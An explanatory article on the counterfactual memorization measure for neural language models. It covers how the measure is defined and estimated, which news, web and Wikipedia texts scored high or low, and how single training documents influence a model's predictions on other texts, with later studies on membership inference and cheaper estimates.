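# Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models (Zhang et al., 2021/2023)

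## How counterfactual memorization is defined and estimated

Counterfactual memorization measures how much a language model's accuracy on a text depends on that text having been in the model's training data. Accuracy here means how well the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. To estimate the counterfactual memorization of a document, researchers train many models, some on data that include the document and some on data that leave it out, and compare how well the two groups predict it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang et al.) introduced the measure in December 2021, and a revised version appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

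Before Zhang et al., most research on memorization tested what training text a model could reproduce. Researchers prompted a model and searched the training data for passages that matched its output. They recovered phone numbers and usernames this way, so the privacy concern was real. But most of the matches were strings that occur often in the training data, such as stock phrases, public knowledge and text from templated pages. A model's ability to complete such a string is poor evidence that it has stored anything from one particular document. Earlier researchers filtered out common strings with rules of thumb. Zhang and colleagues wanted a definition that would exclude these strings without a separate filter and keep the rare details of single documents.

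The 2021 version of the paper explains this aim through an analogy with human memory. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which holds particular events, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as facts and word meanings. The paper assumes that information spread over many documents corresponds to semantic memory and information found in only one document corresponds to episodic memory, and it aims to detect the episodic kind. The 2023 version mentions the analogy only in its discussion of related work, and the mathematics does not depend on it.

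### From leaving one example out to random subsets

The definition comes from research on classifiers, models that assign a label to an input, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined what it means for a training algorithm to memorize a label. Take a dataset $S$ of $n$ labelled examples, and one example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. Let $q_i(T)$ be the probability that a model gives $x_i$ the label $y_i$ after the algorithm has trained it on a dataset $T$. Then

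$$\text{mem}(i) = q_i(S) - q_i(S^{\setminus i})$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$, and the probabilities run over the randomness of training, for instance the random starting weights. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the difference exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. An ordinary photograph of a dog scores about zero, because the other dog photographs are enough to get it right. A dog that someone labelled "teapot" can score close to one, since nothing else in the dataset would lead a model to that answer.

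Feldman also pointed out that the average of this quantity over a dataset equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. A large gap therefore means that the model has memorized a good deal in this sense.

The second probability is hard to estimate because every example needs its own reduced dataset, and each dataset needs more than one training run, since two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. Estimating the value for one example with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, so all $n$ examples take about $n/\sigma^2$. Zhang and colleagues worked with about two million documents per corpus, which would require about 200 million training runs at $\sigma = 0.1$.

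Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training each model on a random subset of the examples. (Chiyuan Zhang is also the first author of the language-model paper.) For each example, the same collection of models can be split into those trained with it and those trained without it, so no example needs its own runs. The total falls to about $1/\sigma^2$ runs, or on the order of 100 for $\sigma = 0.1$, however large the dataset is. For their image experiments, they trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on 70% of the examples.

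This leave-subset-out estimate differs slightly from Feldman's original. It measures the average effect of adding an example to a random subset of the data, while the original measures the effect of adding it to all the rest. Larger subsets bring the two closer together but leave fewer models trained without the example. The difference can matter when a document has a near-duplicate. Suppose the corpus contains exactly one, and each model trains on a quarter of the documents. About three quarters of the models that lack the document also lack its near-duplicate. If the near-duplicate is a perfect substitute, the document still gets roughly three quarters of the score it would have had without one, even though deleting the document from the full corpus would change almost nothing.

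### The score for a text

A language model has no single label to get right, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the label with a general measure $M(f,x)$ of how well a model $f$ performs on a text $x$:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(f_S,x) \,\big|\, x\in S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(f_S,x) \,\big|\, x\notin S\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the full training set, and $f_S$ is the model that results from training on $S$. The first term is the expected performance over subsets that contain $x$, and the second is the expected performance over subsets that lack it. In practice one trains $m$ models on subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and takes averages. If $k$ of the subsets contain $x$, and $a_i$ is the performance on $x$ of the model trained on $S_i$, the estimate is

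$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i:\,x\in S_i} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{i:\,x\notin S_i} a_i$$

The models whose training subset contained $x$ are the IN models for $x$, and the others are its OUT models. A single model is IN for some texts and OUT for the rest.

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" uses per-token accuracy for $M$. This is the share of positions in the text where the model's most probable next token, given the true preceding tokens, is correct. Because the model always receives the true context, a mistake at one position does not affect later predictions, and the model never has to generate the text unaided.

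Zhang et al. trained 400 models for each corpus, each on a random 25% of the documents. Each text therefore has about 100 models trained with it (IN models) and 300 trained without it (OUT models). The split is approximate because the corpora are too big to hold in memory and shuffle, so a hash function decides whether each document enters a given subset.

The numbers in this example are invented. For a 500-token news report, the roughly 100 IN models correctly predict 310 tokens on average, an accuracy of 0.62, and the OUT models predict 205, an accuracy of 0.41. The score is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21. For a page that a website generated from a template, along with thousands of near-identical pages, the IN models might reach 0.93 and the OUT models 0.91, for a score of 0.02. The definition is intended to give such a page a score close to zero, even though any of the 400 models could complete it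 almost perfectly.

On RealNews, a corpus of news articles, the models got 47.59% of tokens right in their training text and 31.09% in held-out text. Feldman's result about averages implies that the average score there should be roughly the difference, 0.165, so 0.21 is slightly above average.

### How many models are enough

Zhang and colleagues tested the reliability of the scores by dividing their 400 models into separate sets and ranking all the texts with each set. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Sets of 6 models gave unstable rankings. With 96 models per set, the correlation was levelling off near 1, although a figure caption in the paper gives 192 as the start of convergence. The ranking from 192 models matched the ranking from all 400 with a correlation of at least 0.992 on every corpus. Because the 192 models are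 among the 400, some of that agreement is automatic, and the comparison between separate sets is better evidence.

Rankings can agree while individual scores are still noisy. For a classifier, Feldman and Zhang proved that with $t$ models, and with $p$ the smaller of the included and excluded fractions, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

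With $p = 0.25$ and $t = 400$, the three terms are 0.01, about 0.0033 and about 0.001. Their sum, 0.0143, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the real error were that large, the invented news report's 0.21 would be less than two standard deviations from zero, and the method would be of little use for judging single texts.

The actual error is much smaller than the bound. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed each text's score from separate sets of 192 models, the standard deviations clustered near zero. The bound is loose for three reasons. It assumes that every answer is as random as possible, but nearly all the models agree on most examples. The proof also uses half of the runs for each of the two averages, while in practice every run contributes to both. Finally, per-token accuracy is an average over a whole document, so it varies less between runs than a classifier's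 answer, which is either right or wrong.

The choice of accuracy measure changes the ranking more than the number of models does. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a text that the OUT models predict at 0.95 can score at most 0.05, and differences between such texts are compressed. The same happens near zero. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tried the logit of the accuracy, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.54 and a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 are equal in raw accuracy, but on the logit scale the second is about ten times the first. The raw and logit scores correlated at 0.947 on RealNews, 0.903 on C4 (a broad sample of web pages) and 0.944 on Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles). Zhang and colleagues kept raw accuracy because its values are easier to interpret. Raw accuracy seems reasonable for finding strongly memorized texts, but the logit is better for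 comparing texts that are all very easy or all very hard.

### Short secrets in long documents

Averaging over a whole document can hide the memorization of a short passage, and training more models cannot fix this. Suppose a 500-token email contains a 10-token account number, and every IN model gets all 10 tokens right while every OUT model gets them all wrong. The account number then contributes only 10/500, or 0.02, to the score. This is close to the worst case for privacy, but the email's score would look the same as that of the harmless template page above.

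*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much memorization can be hidden by averaging over all the tokens of an example. The paper studies fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller and often more sensitive dataset. In one set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic job applications containing secret codes. They trained each of 35 configurations twice, once to the point where performance on held-out data was best and once well past it, which should increase memorization. Measures computed on the secret codes alone indicated more memorization after the longer training in 91 to 94% of the configurations. Measures averaged over all the tokens did so in only 66 to 69%, where chance would give 50%.

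The remedy fits within the existing definition, because $M$ can be accuracy on a chosen set of tokens, and the same 400 models can be reused. But someone would first have to mark the sensitive tokens, and nobody has done that for the two million web documents.

### A training procedure or a particular model

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. The score averages over hundreds of models that differ in starting weights, training data and data order. They argued that it therefore measures how strongly an architecture and training procedure tend to memorize a text, not whether a particular model, such as one a company has released, has memorized it. Averaging over data orders also hides any effect of when the text appeared in training.

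The objection is correct, but averaging reduces the noise caused by randomness in training. Zhang and colleagues considered training only two models that differ in one document, and rejected the idea because this noise would hide the document's effect. The average is useful to a researcher asking which kinds of text tend to be memorized, but not to a person asking whether a deployed model contains their medical record.

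Lesci and colleagues borrowed their alternative, difference-in-differences, from econometrics. It needs only one training run, provided that the developers saved copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of the texts that the model trained on at step $g$, and let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the same average for texts it never trained on. (The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it.) The estimate is

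$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

The first bracket is how much the model has improved on the batch since just before it trained on it. Part of that improvement would have happened anyway, and the second bracket estimates this part from the held-out texts. If the batch improves by 12 units and the held-out texts by 9, the estimated memorization is 3. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it as much as on the held-out texts. It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

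The method estimates memorization per batch rather than per text, because parallel trends is plausible for averages over many texts but implausible for any single one. Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The public checkpoints they used are a thousand steps apart, so they had to treat each thousand batches as one group, from which they sampled 100 sequences. A group's average can be near zero even if a few of its texts are strongly memorized.

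Even so, the results cover things that the 400-model design leaves out. Larger Pythia models memorized more and retained it longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorization. The immediate effect of training on a batch rose and fell with the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Much of that effect had disappeared by the end of the first pass through the data, when the most recent batches were the best remembered. Lesci and colleagues therefore suggested that developers who must train on texts they would rather not have memorized should put them early. They also found that memorization patterns in a 410-million-parameter model predicted those in the 12-billion-parameter model fairly well, which is useful to anyone who cannot afford to experiment at full size.

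### Cheaper estimates

Two papers from 2026 try to recover something like the counterfactual score for single texts without hundreds of training runs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cut the number of models to two. They split the dataset at random into halves and train one model on each half with the same recipe. For a text in the first half, the first model is the target and the second is the reference, and for a text in the second half the roles are reversed. At each chosen token $x_t$ they compute the target reference advantage:

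$$\text{TRA}_t(x) = \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the target model assigns the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the reference model assigns it 0.001, the advantage is $\log 500$, or about 6.2. Patterns found in both halves of the data raise both probabilities, so their effects cancel out in the ratio.

Averaged over random splits and training runs, the advantage equals counterfactual memorization exactly, with log-likelihood as the measure $M$ and each model trained on half of the data. A single pair of models therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, as the paper that uses this method acknowledges. Two models are enough to compare training recipes, because the noise partly averages out over hundreds of secrets, but too few to judge reliably whether a model memorized one person's phone number. The paper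 mainly uses the advantage during training, where it adds a penalty whenever the advantage at a token grows too large.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, do without retraining altogether. They divide a training text into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$ and count it as memorized if it passes two tests:

$$P(s\mid p) > m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

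The first test requires that the model be reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its own prefix. The second requires that the suffix be much more likely there than elsewhere. The estimate of $P(s)$ is the suffix's average probability after thousands of random prefixes from the training data. In the paper's example, a model may well produce "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by", but it would also produce that name in plenty of other places, so the ratio stays low.

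To test whether the ratio tracks the counterfactual score, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and, for each of 50 prefix–suffix pairs, retrained a model without that pair. The two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 and a Spearman correlation of 0.65. These correlations are respectable for a method that needs no retraining, but they are far below the correlation of 0.9 or more between the raw and logit versions of the original score, and 50 pairs is a small sample. Tiwari and colleagues recommend using the ratio to rank texts, not as a calibrated substitute for the counterfactual score.

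They then applied the two tests to the OPT and Llama models, which no outside group could retrain hundreds of times. Earlier work would have called the sequences that passed the first test memorized, but between 55% and 90% of them failed the second. The share depends on the threshold $n$, which they set separately for each model using examples of easily predicted text.

The ratio filters out suffixes that are common everywhere, but no choice of threshold would let it separate a fact that many documents share from a detail that only one contains. For example, "Ouagadougou" is very unlikely after a random prefix and very likely after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", so the ratio is very large and the sentence counts as memorized. But thousands of documents state the same fact, so a model trained without this particular sentence would complete it just as well. The sentence's counterfactual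 memorization is therefore close to zero.

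## Which texts scored high and low in RealNews, C4 and Wiki40B

Zhang and colleagues scored texts from RealNews, C4 and the English part of Wiki40B. They kept only the first $2^{21}$ documents (about 2.1 million) of each corpus to save computation and make the corpora easier to compare, and trained each model on roughly 520,000 of them.

The models were decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, with about 112 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained for 60 epochs, or full passes over the training data, so an IN model processed the text in question 60 times. The models began to overfit at around epoch 5, when their accuracy on validation text, which none of them had trained on, started to fall. Zhang and colleagues kept training them so that they would fit the training data closely enough for memorization to show.

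| Corpus | Accuracy on training text | Accuracy on validation text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 47.59% | 31.09% | 16.50 points |
| C4 | 44.21% | 27.90% | 16.31 points |
| Wiki40B | 66.35% | 49.55% | 16.80 points |

Wiki40B was much easier to predict than RealNews or C4, but the gap between accuracy on training texts and on held-out texts was nearly the same for all three. Feldman showed that the average memorization score equals this gap in expectation, so the average should be about 0.16 or 0.17 in each corpus.

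### From greyhound results to stock-option notices

A December 1937 news item about job discrimination against Jews in the United States, written all in capital letters, scored 0.6546, near the top of the RealNews scale. A page of greyhound racing results scored 0.6324. It consists almost entirely of names, times and odds, and no other article would help a model predict that Rushy Dusky won the 2.27 at Swindon at 10-1. A page mostly in Arabic about the Australian custom of acknowledging the traditional owners of the land scored 0.5807, and a recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles scored 0.5755.

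The score is the IN models' accuracy minus the OUT models' accuracy, and both must lie between 0 and 100%. The 1937 item's score of 0.6546 therefore means that the IN models predicted at least 65% of it correctly and the OUT models at most 35%. Average accuracy on training text was 47.59%, so the models trained on this strange document predicted it much better than the typical article in their training data.

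Ordinary reports of particular events scored lower. An article about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.2835, and a Reuters report on the arrest of a Bahraini human rights activist scored 0.1536, close to the average. Templated texts scored lowest. Two notices about newly listed stock options, one for Digital Realty Trust and one for Abercrombie & Fitch, scored 0.0361 and 0.0356. They are nearly identical apart from the company, dates and figures, and the corpus contains many more like them.

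C4 and Wikipedia follow the same pattern. The highest-scoring C4 page that Zhang and colleagues reproduce (0.7560) advertises a pirated computer game and includes a picture made of text characters. A shampoo advertisement with a long list of ingredients scored 0.4794. Placeholder pages for former pupils of American high schools scored about 0.01, and two advertisements for bathroom fitters, written from a template reused for many small towns, scored slightly below zero, presumably because of noise in the estimate. In Wikipedia, a list of publications in Russian and Azerbaijani scored 0.5121, and an article containing computer code scored 0.4947. The one-sentence articles on Mack Creek Village and Longdale, two unincorporated communities in Virginia, scored about 0.02 because Wikipedia has many articles that differ from them only in the names of the place and county.

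A document with a low score can still contain unique information. The Wikipedia article on the German submarine U-295 scored 0.0115, which means that models trained on it predicted only about one more token in a hundred correctly than models that were not. The article's long technical description resembles those of other submarines of the same type, but the article also recounts the boat's own patrols, including an attack that damaged a British frigate near Murmansk in November 1944.

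Zhang and colleagues tested whether removing near-duplicates from C4 would change the scores, using a deduplicated version of the corpus made by earlier researchers. The distribution of scores was much the same. They suggest that the deduplication was too cautious to change it, since it removed only about 3% of the documents and left many of the school placeholder pages.

### Why the easiest and hardest texts both score low

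Zhang and colleagues plotted every text's memorization score against its simplicity, which is the sum of its IN and OUT accuracy. Easy texts generally scored low, the hardest texts also scored low, and texts of intermediate difficulty scored highest.

Part of this shape comes from the compression of scores near the ends of the accuracy scale. Let $m$ be the score and $s$ the simplicity of a text. Because both accuracies lie between 0 and 1,

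$$m \le \min(s,\; 2-s)$$

A text with a simplicity of 0.2 or 1.8 can score at most 0.2. A text can score close to 1 only if its simplicity $s$ is near 1, and even then it may score low.

Easy texts score low because the OUT models can already predict most of their tokens from what they learned from other documents, so training on the texts themselves adds little. The hardest texts also score low, because even the IN models fail to learn them after 60 passes. Many of these are badly formatted, in a foreign language or garbage. The greyhound results are in between, since a model cannot predict them from other articles but can learn them by training on them.

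Foreign and oddly formatted texts appear among both the highest and lowest scorers, so the common description of high scorers as "unusual" text is incomplete. An unusual text scores high only if the IN models learn it. Zhang and colleagues do not establish why the models learned the Arabic page but failed to learn other foreign text. Wikipedia has fewer garbage texts, so fewer points fall in the hardest region of its plot, and its scores cover a slightly narrower range.

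### Differences between websites

RealNews and C4 record each document's web address, so Zhang and colleagues could compare websites by their 95th percentile, the score that only 5% of a website's documents exceed. This value was similar across websites with many documents but varied widely across those with few. Some of that variation is probably chance, since the 95th percentile for a website with 50 documents depends on its two or three highest scores.

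In RealNews, reuters.com had the most documents and a low average score. The United Nations Digital Library (digitallibrary.un.org) scored high, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because it has many multilingual documents. They also suggest that zap2it.com scored high because its television listings become long strings of times and titles once the page layout is removed. They suspect that hotair.com, a commentary site, scored low because it often quotes passages from other news articles in the corpus.

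All three explanations are conjectures that fit the individual highest- and lowest-scoring texts. Zhang and colleagues did not test them, for instance by removing the quotations from hotair.com posts and scoring the rest. Their count of near-duplicates could not confirm or rule out the explanations either, because a post that quotes three paragraphs of an article is not a near-duplicate of it.

The very low scores of unitedstateszipcodes.org, a website in C4, have a more certain explanation. The site generates a page for each American postal code from common templates, and the measure is designed to give such pages low scores.

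### Growth over 60 epochs

Zhang and colleagues also computed the scores at several points during training. In RealNews, 59% of the texts had scores that rose from each point to the next. No text's score fell by a meaningful amount, apart from noise and some instability early in training. The number of texts with very high scores kept growing, but 85% of texts never exceeded 0.2, and 0.5% never exceeded 0.1.

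These figures imply that more than 84% of RealNews articles scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The Texas school story, the paper's example of intermediate memorization, is therefore in the top 15%. The stock-option notices are among the very few articles with the lowest scores, perhaps one in 200. Nearly all the other articles had a measurable effect on how well the models predicted them, which is less surprising after 60 training passes than it would be after one.

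### Larger models and fewer passes

Developers usually train large models for one epoch or a few. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a design similar to Zhang and colleagues' under these more typical conditions. They trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters for one epoch on random halves of large samples of C4. They then tried to tell whether a text had been in a model's training data by comparing the model's loss on the text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) with the losses of 128 other models, some trained with the text and some without it.

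They report success as an AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. After one epoch, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. It showed no steady trend with model size, as the 85-million-parameter model had the highest value and the 1-billion-parameter model one of the lowest. So for most texts, a single pass makes only a small difference compared with the ordinary variation between models.

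When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two epochs on half of the data, instead of one epoch on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The smaller dataset may have contributed to the increase as well as the second epoch, because they changed both at once.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied repetition in larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages from books, invented biographies and test questions into the training data, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so they could compare seen and unseen texts within one model. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the AUC for distinguishing seen from unseen passages of obscure books by loss alone was 0.539 after one copy, 0.732 after 16 and 0.996 after 64. Zhang and colleagues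 trained for 60 passes, which is close to 64 copies, so their scores are probably a better guide to how a large model memorizes heavily repeated text than to how it memorizes text it sees once.

Besides the number of copies, memorization depends on the size of the corpus, the size of the model and when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and that the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter one. When they inserted texts only in the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, the finished model had not memorized them. The 60-epoch design rules out this kind of forgetting because every document appears again in the last epoch.

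Very large models may need much less repetition. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers trained existing Llama models further on sets of documents and counted how many they could reproduce exactly. After six passes, models of 1 to 13 billion parameters reproduced less than 1% of the documents, but two 70-billion-parameter models reproduced 47% and 67%. Models of 70 billion parameters or more reproduced about 5% after a single pass. Exact reproduction is a different and stricter test than a gain in per-token accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that the training settings they used for every model probably do not suit all sizes. Even so, the jump from under 1% to around half is large enough to matter when extrapolating from models of 112 million parameters.

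Another reason for caution is that Lesci and colleagues, studying Pythia, found memorization in the 12-billion-parameter model harder to predict from the 70- and 160-million-parameter models than from the 410-million-parameter one. The model Zhang and colleagues used was between the two smallest in size. This may be peculiar to Pythia, whose smallest models had unstable training.

Specific values, such as the average of 0.165, therefore apply to this setup and should not be carried over to a modern model. Templated text is much more likely to still score low, because the definition gives a low score to text whose template a model can learn from other documents. It is unclear whether racing results and recipes would still score near the top in a model with many billions of parameters, since none of these experiments ranks ordinary web documents by counterfactual score at that size.

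### Other languages

The corpora are mostly English, so a model has few other documents from which to learn Arabic, Russian or Indonesian. Pages in these languages scored high but would probably score lower in a corpus of their own language, so their high scores are poor evidence about the languages themselves.

Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, compared English, Spanish, French and Italian. Using 10,000 medical sentences, they trained ten classifiers for each language, starting from an existing model for that language. A sentence's score was the difference in loss between classifiers trained on it and those that were not. Most scores were near zero in every language. In Spanish, more than 95% were below 0.02. English and Italian had tails reaching 0.08 to 0.10, and French had a few outliers above 0.15. Mishra and colleagues attribute the differences to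 the languages' structure, such as the redundancy of Italian and the richer word forms of French.

The experiment is a weak test of that explanation and an even weaker check on the results of Zhang and colleagues. The classifiers learned to sort sentences into nine groups by length, which can be learned without storing much of what a sentence says. Each language also had its own base model, with different pretraining data and a different tokenizer, and any of these could have produced the differences. Ten models is also a small number for scoring individual texts.

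## Tracing predictions and generated text to single training documents

Counterfactual memorization compares IN and OUT models on the training text itself. The same comparison on a different text measures how much the training text helps a model predict that other text. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of a training text $x$ on a text $x'$ as

$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}\big[M(f_S,x') \,\big|\, x\in S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(f_S,x') \,\big|\, x\notin S\big]$$

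If $x'$ is $x$ itself, the influence equals $\text{mem}(x)$, so memorization is a text's influence on itself, or self-influence. $x'$ can also be another training document, a validation document or a text generated by another model.

The 400 models already trained are enough to estimate influence for every pair of texts. Each model predicts $x'$ once, and the same 400 accuracies are regrouped into IN and OUT for each training text. One round of predictions therefore gives the influence of all two million training documents on $x'$.

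Picking the largest of so many estimates will produce some false matches, because a few documents will happen to be in the training subsets of models that did well on $x'$ for other reasons. Suppose the models' accuracies on $x'$ have a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure). Each influence estimate then has a standard error of $0.03\sqrt{1/100+1/300}$, or about 0.0035. The largest of two million such estimates would be around 0.017 even if no document had any influence.

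### Influence on validation texts

Most validation texts receive almost no influence from any single training document. Zhang and colleagues plotted the influence of every training document on three validation texts. For a randomly chosen text, which they consider typical, all the values were close to zero. This would be expected if most of the patterns that help a model predict a news article also occur in many other articles. For the other two texts, selected for their high and intermediate max-influence, one or a few training documents had far more influence than the rest.

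The RealNews pairs below run from high to low influence. The last column is the training text's own memorization score.

| Validation text and training text | Influence | Memorization |
|---|---|---|
| A Reuters report on an excavation near the Dead Sea, at two web addresses | 0.3780 | 0.3780 |
| An Associated Press report on a book by Benedict XVI, on two websites | 0.1209 | 0.1650 |
| Two newspapers' reports on the same ice hockey game | 0.0673 | 0.1439 |
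| Two broadcasters' reports on a recall of ground turkey | 0.0360 | 0.2094 |
| An Indian minister's remarks on Darwin and Newton, and an offer by Hosni Mubarak to visit Israel | 0.0155 | 0.1927 |

The web addresses of the two copies of the Dead Sea report differ only in "http" versus "https". Their text is identical, so every model predicts both equally well, and the influence equals the memorization score. The pair is also a case of data contamination, because a validation set should contain only unseen text. Earlier studies had found such contamination in other collections of web text.

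The two copies of the Associated Press report are nearly identical except for the agency credit and a line with the reporter's Twitter address. The influence is still only 0.1209, mainly because the training copy's own score is low. Other websites in the corpus probably carried the same report, so many of the OUT models would have learned it too.

The hockey reports share long passages, but one has a rewritten opening and several other changed sentences. The training report's influence on the validation report is a little less than half of its own memorization score. For the turkey recall articles, the influence is only about a sixth of that score. The training article lists package sizes, dates and product codes that the validation article leaves out, so memorizing them would not help a model predict the validation article. The text the two articles share is mostly official language that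 also appears in other recall notices.

Zhang and colleagues saw no relation between the paired texts when the influence was below 0.02, as in the Mubarak pair. In the 2021 version of their paper, they explain that the signal-to-noise ratio is too low in this range. The 2023 version has "high" instead of "low", which must be a mistake.

In C4 and Wikipedia, a training document can strongly influence a model's predictions on a document about a different subject. Wikipedia's article on the 2018 Missouri Valley Conference men's soccer tournament has an influence of 0.2863 on the article about the 2017 tournament. The two articles explain the rules in the same words but name different regular-season winners. Models trained on the 2018 article learned how such an article is worded, rather than facts about the 2017 season.

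Influence can also miss the transfer of a single fact, just as the memorization score can miss a short secret in a long document. A five-token name in a 500-token validation article can add at most 0.01 to the influence score, which is below the level at which Zhang and colleagues could see any relation between the training and validation texts. Their examples include no pairs linked only by a single fact, but this is poor evidence that models do not learn facts from single documents.

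### Memorization and the long tail

Strong influence generally requires high memorization. If a model can learn to predict a training text from other documents, it can usually learn to predict similar texts without that training text too. But a high memorization score does not guarantee strong influence. Max-influence on validation texts dropped markedly among training texts that scored above 0.4.

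Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. Many of these texts are garbage that a model can predict only by memorizing, and they contain nothing useful for predicting other documents. Others may contain rare and useful information, but the validation set is much smaller than the training set and may have no document where that information is relevant. Near-duplicates may also contribute. If a text has enough of them for one to end up in the validation set, it probably has some in the training set too, and those lower its memorization score.

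The drop is relevant to Feldman's long-tail theory of why models memorize. According to the theory, rare kinds of example make up a large part of natural data. A learner with only one example of a rare kind cannot tell whether that example is representative, an outlier or a labelling error. Memorizing a representative example improves predictions for others of its kind, so the learner has to memorize the useless examples along with the useful ones to come close to the best possible accuracy.

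If this is right, there should be many test examples that a model gets right largely because of one memorized training example. Feldman and Zhang looked for them in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found 1,641 pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image.

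They also tested the influencers' effect by removing them from CIFAR-100, a collection of smaller images, and retraining. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the test images that the removed images had strongly influenced, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so nearly all the benefit of training on the influencers had gone to the test images paired with them.

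The drop in max-influence above 0.4 is compatible with the long-tail theory, which predicts both useful and useless memorization. But the text experiments support the theory less strongly than the image experiments. Feldman and Zhang found that image pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of their pairs were below that level, and most of these showed similar subjects in separate sets of photographs. In the text experiments, even pairs with intermediate influence share whole paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues also did not remove the influential documents and retrain, so it is unclear how much a language model's accuracy on new text depends on them.

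### Text generated by Grover

Zhang and colleagues also searched for training documents that influence machine-written text. They took 24,576 published outputs of Grover-Mega, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Grover, a news-writing model trained on RealNews. High influences were rarer for these outputs than for validation texts, and the largest were only about half as large.

One of the stronger examples is a generated list of exchange rates for the Azerbaijani manat, dated 15 April. A training article with the rates for 15 March had an influence of 0.1805 on it. The two have the same layout and much the same wording, but different figures. Near the other end of the range, a Reuters article on India's 2018 monsoon forecast had an influence of only 0.0218 on a generated report about India's monsoon forecast, although both define average rainfall in almost the same words. If Reuters repeats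 that definition in its forecast stories every year, no single story would have much influence.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the weak result. First, there are far fewer published outputs than validation texts, which left many memorized documents with no counterpart among the outputs. Second, Grover's training data was all of RealNews, but Zhang and colleagues searched only about the first two million documents and could have missed stronger influencers in the rest.

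A more basic limitation is that Zhang and colleagues measured influence on their own 112-million-parameter models and never retrained Grover. The influence of 0.1805 means these small models predicted the generated list better if they had trained on the March article. This is good evidence that the list resembles that article in ways the models could not learn as well from other documents in the searched part of RealNews. But Grover could have learned the layout from similar lists elsewhere in RealNews, and might have written the same text without the March article. Low influence does not rule out copying either, because if Grover reproduced a passage that appears in fifty articles, each of them could have almost no influence.

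Small models may still be a useful guide to larger ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a 67-million-parameter model learns grammar, cites a finding by Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. This makes the March article a plausible source, but a general correlation cannot show where one particular generated text came from.

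### Influence between texts with the same meaning

In the strongest pairs, the two texts shared much of their wording. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that larger models would also show influence between texts that share meaning but not wording. Testing this directly would require training hundreds of large models. Later researchers have mostly relied on influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training text from a single trained model:

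$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on a training text $z$, and its gradient $\nabla L(z)$ points in the direction in which changing the parameters increases this loss fastest. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction. The result is large and positive when a parameter change that improves the model's predictions for $z$ also improves them for $z'$.

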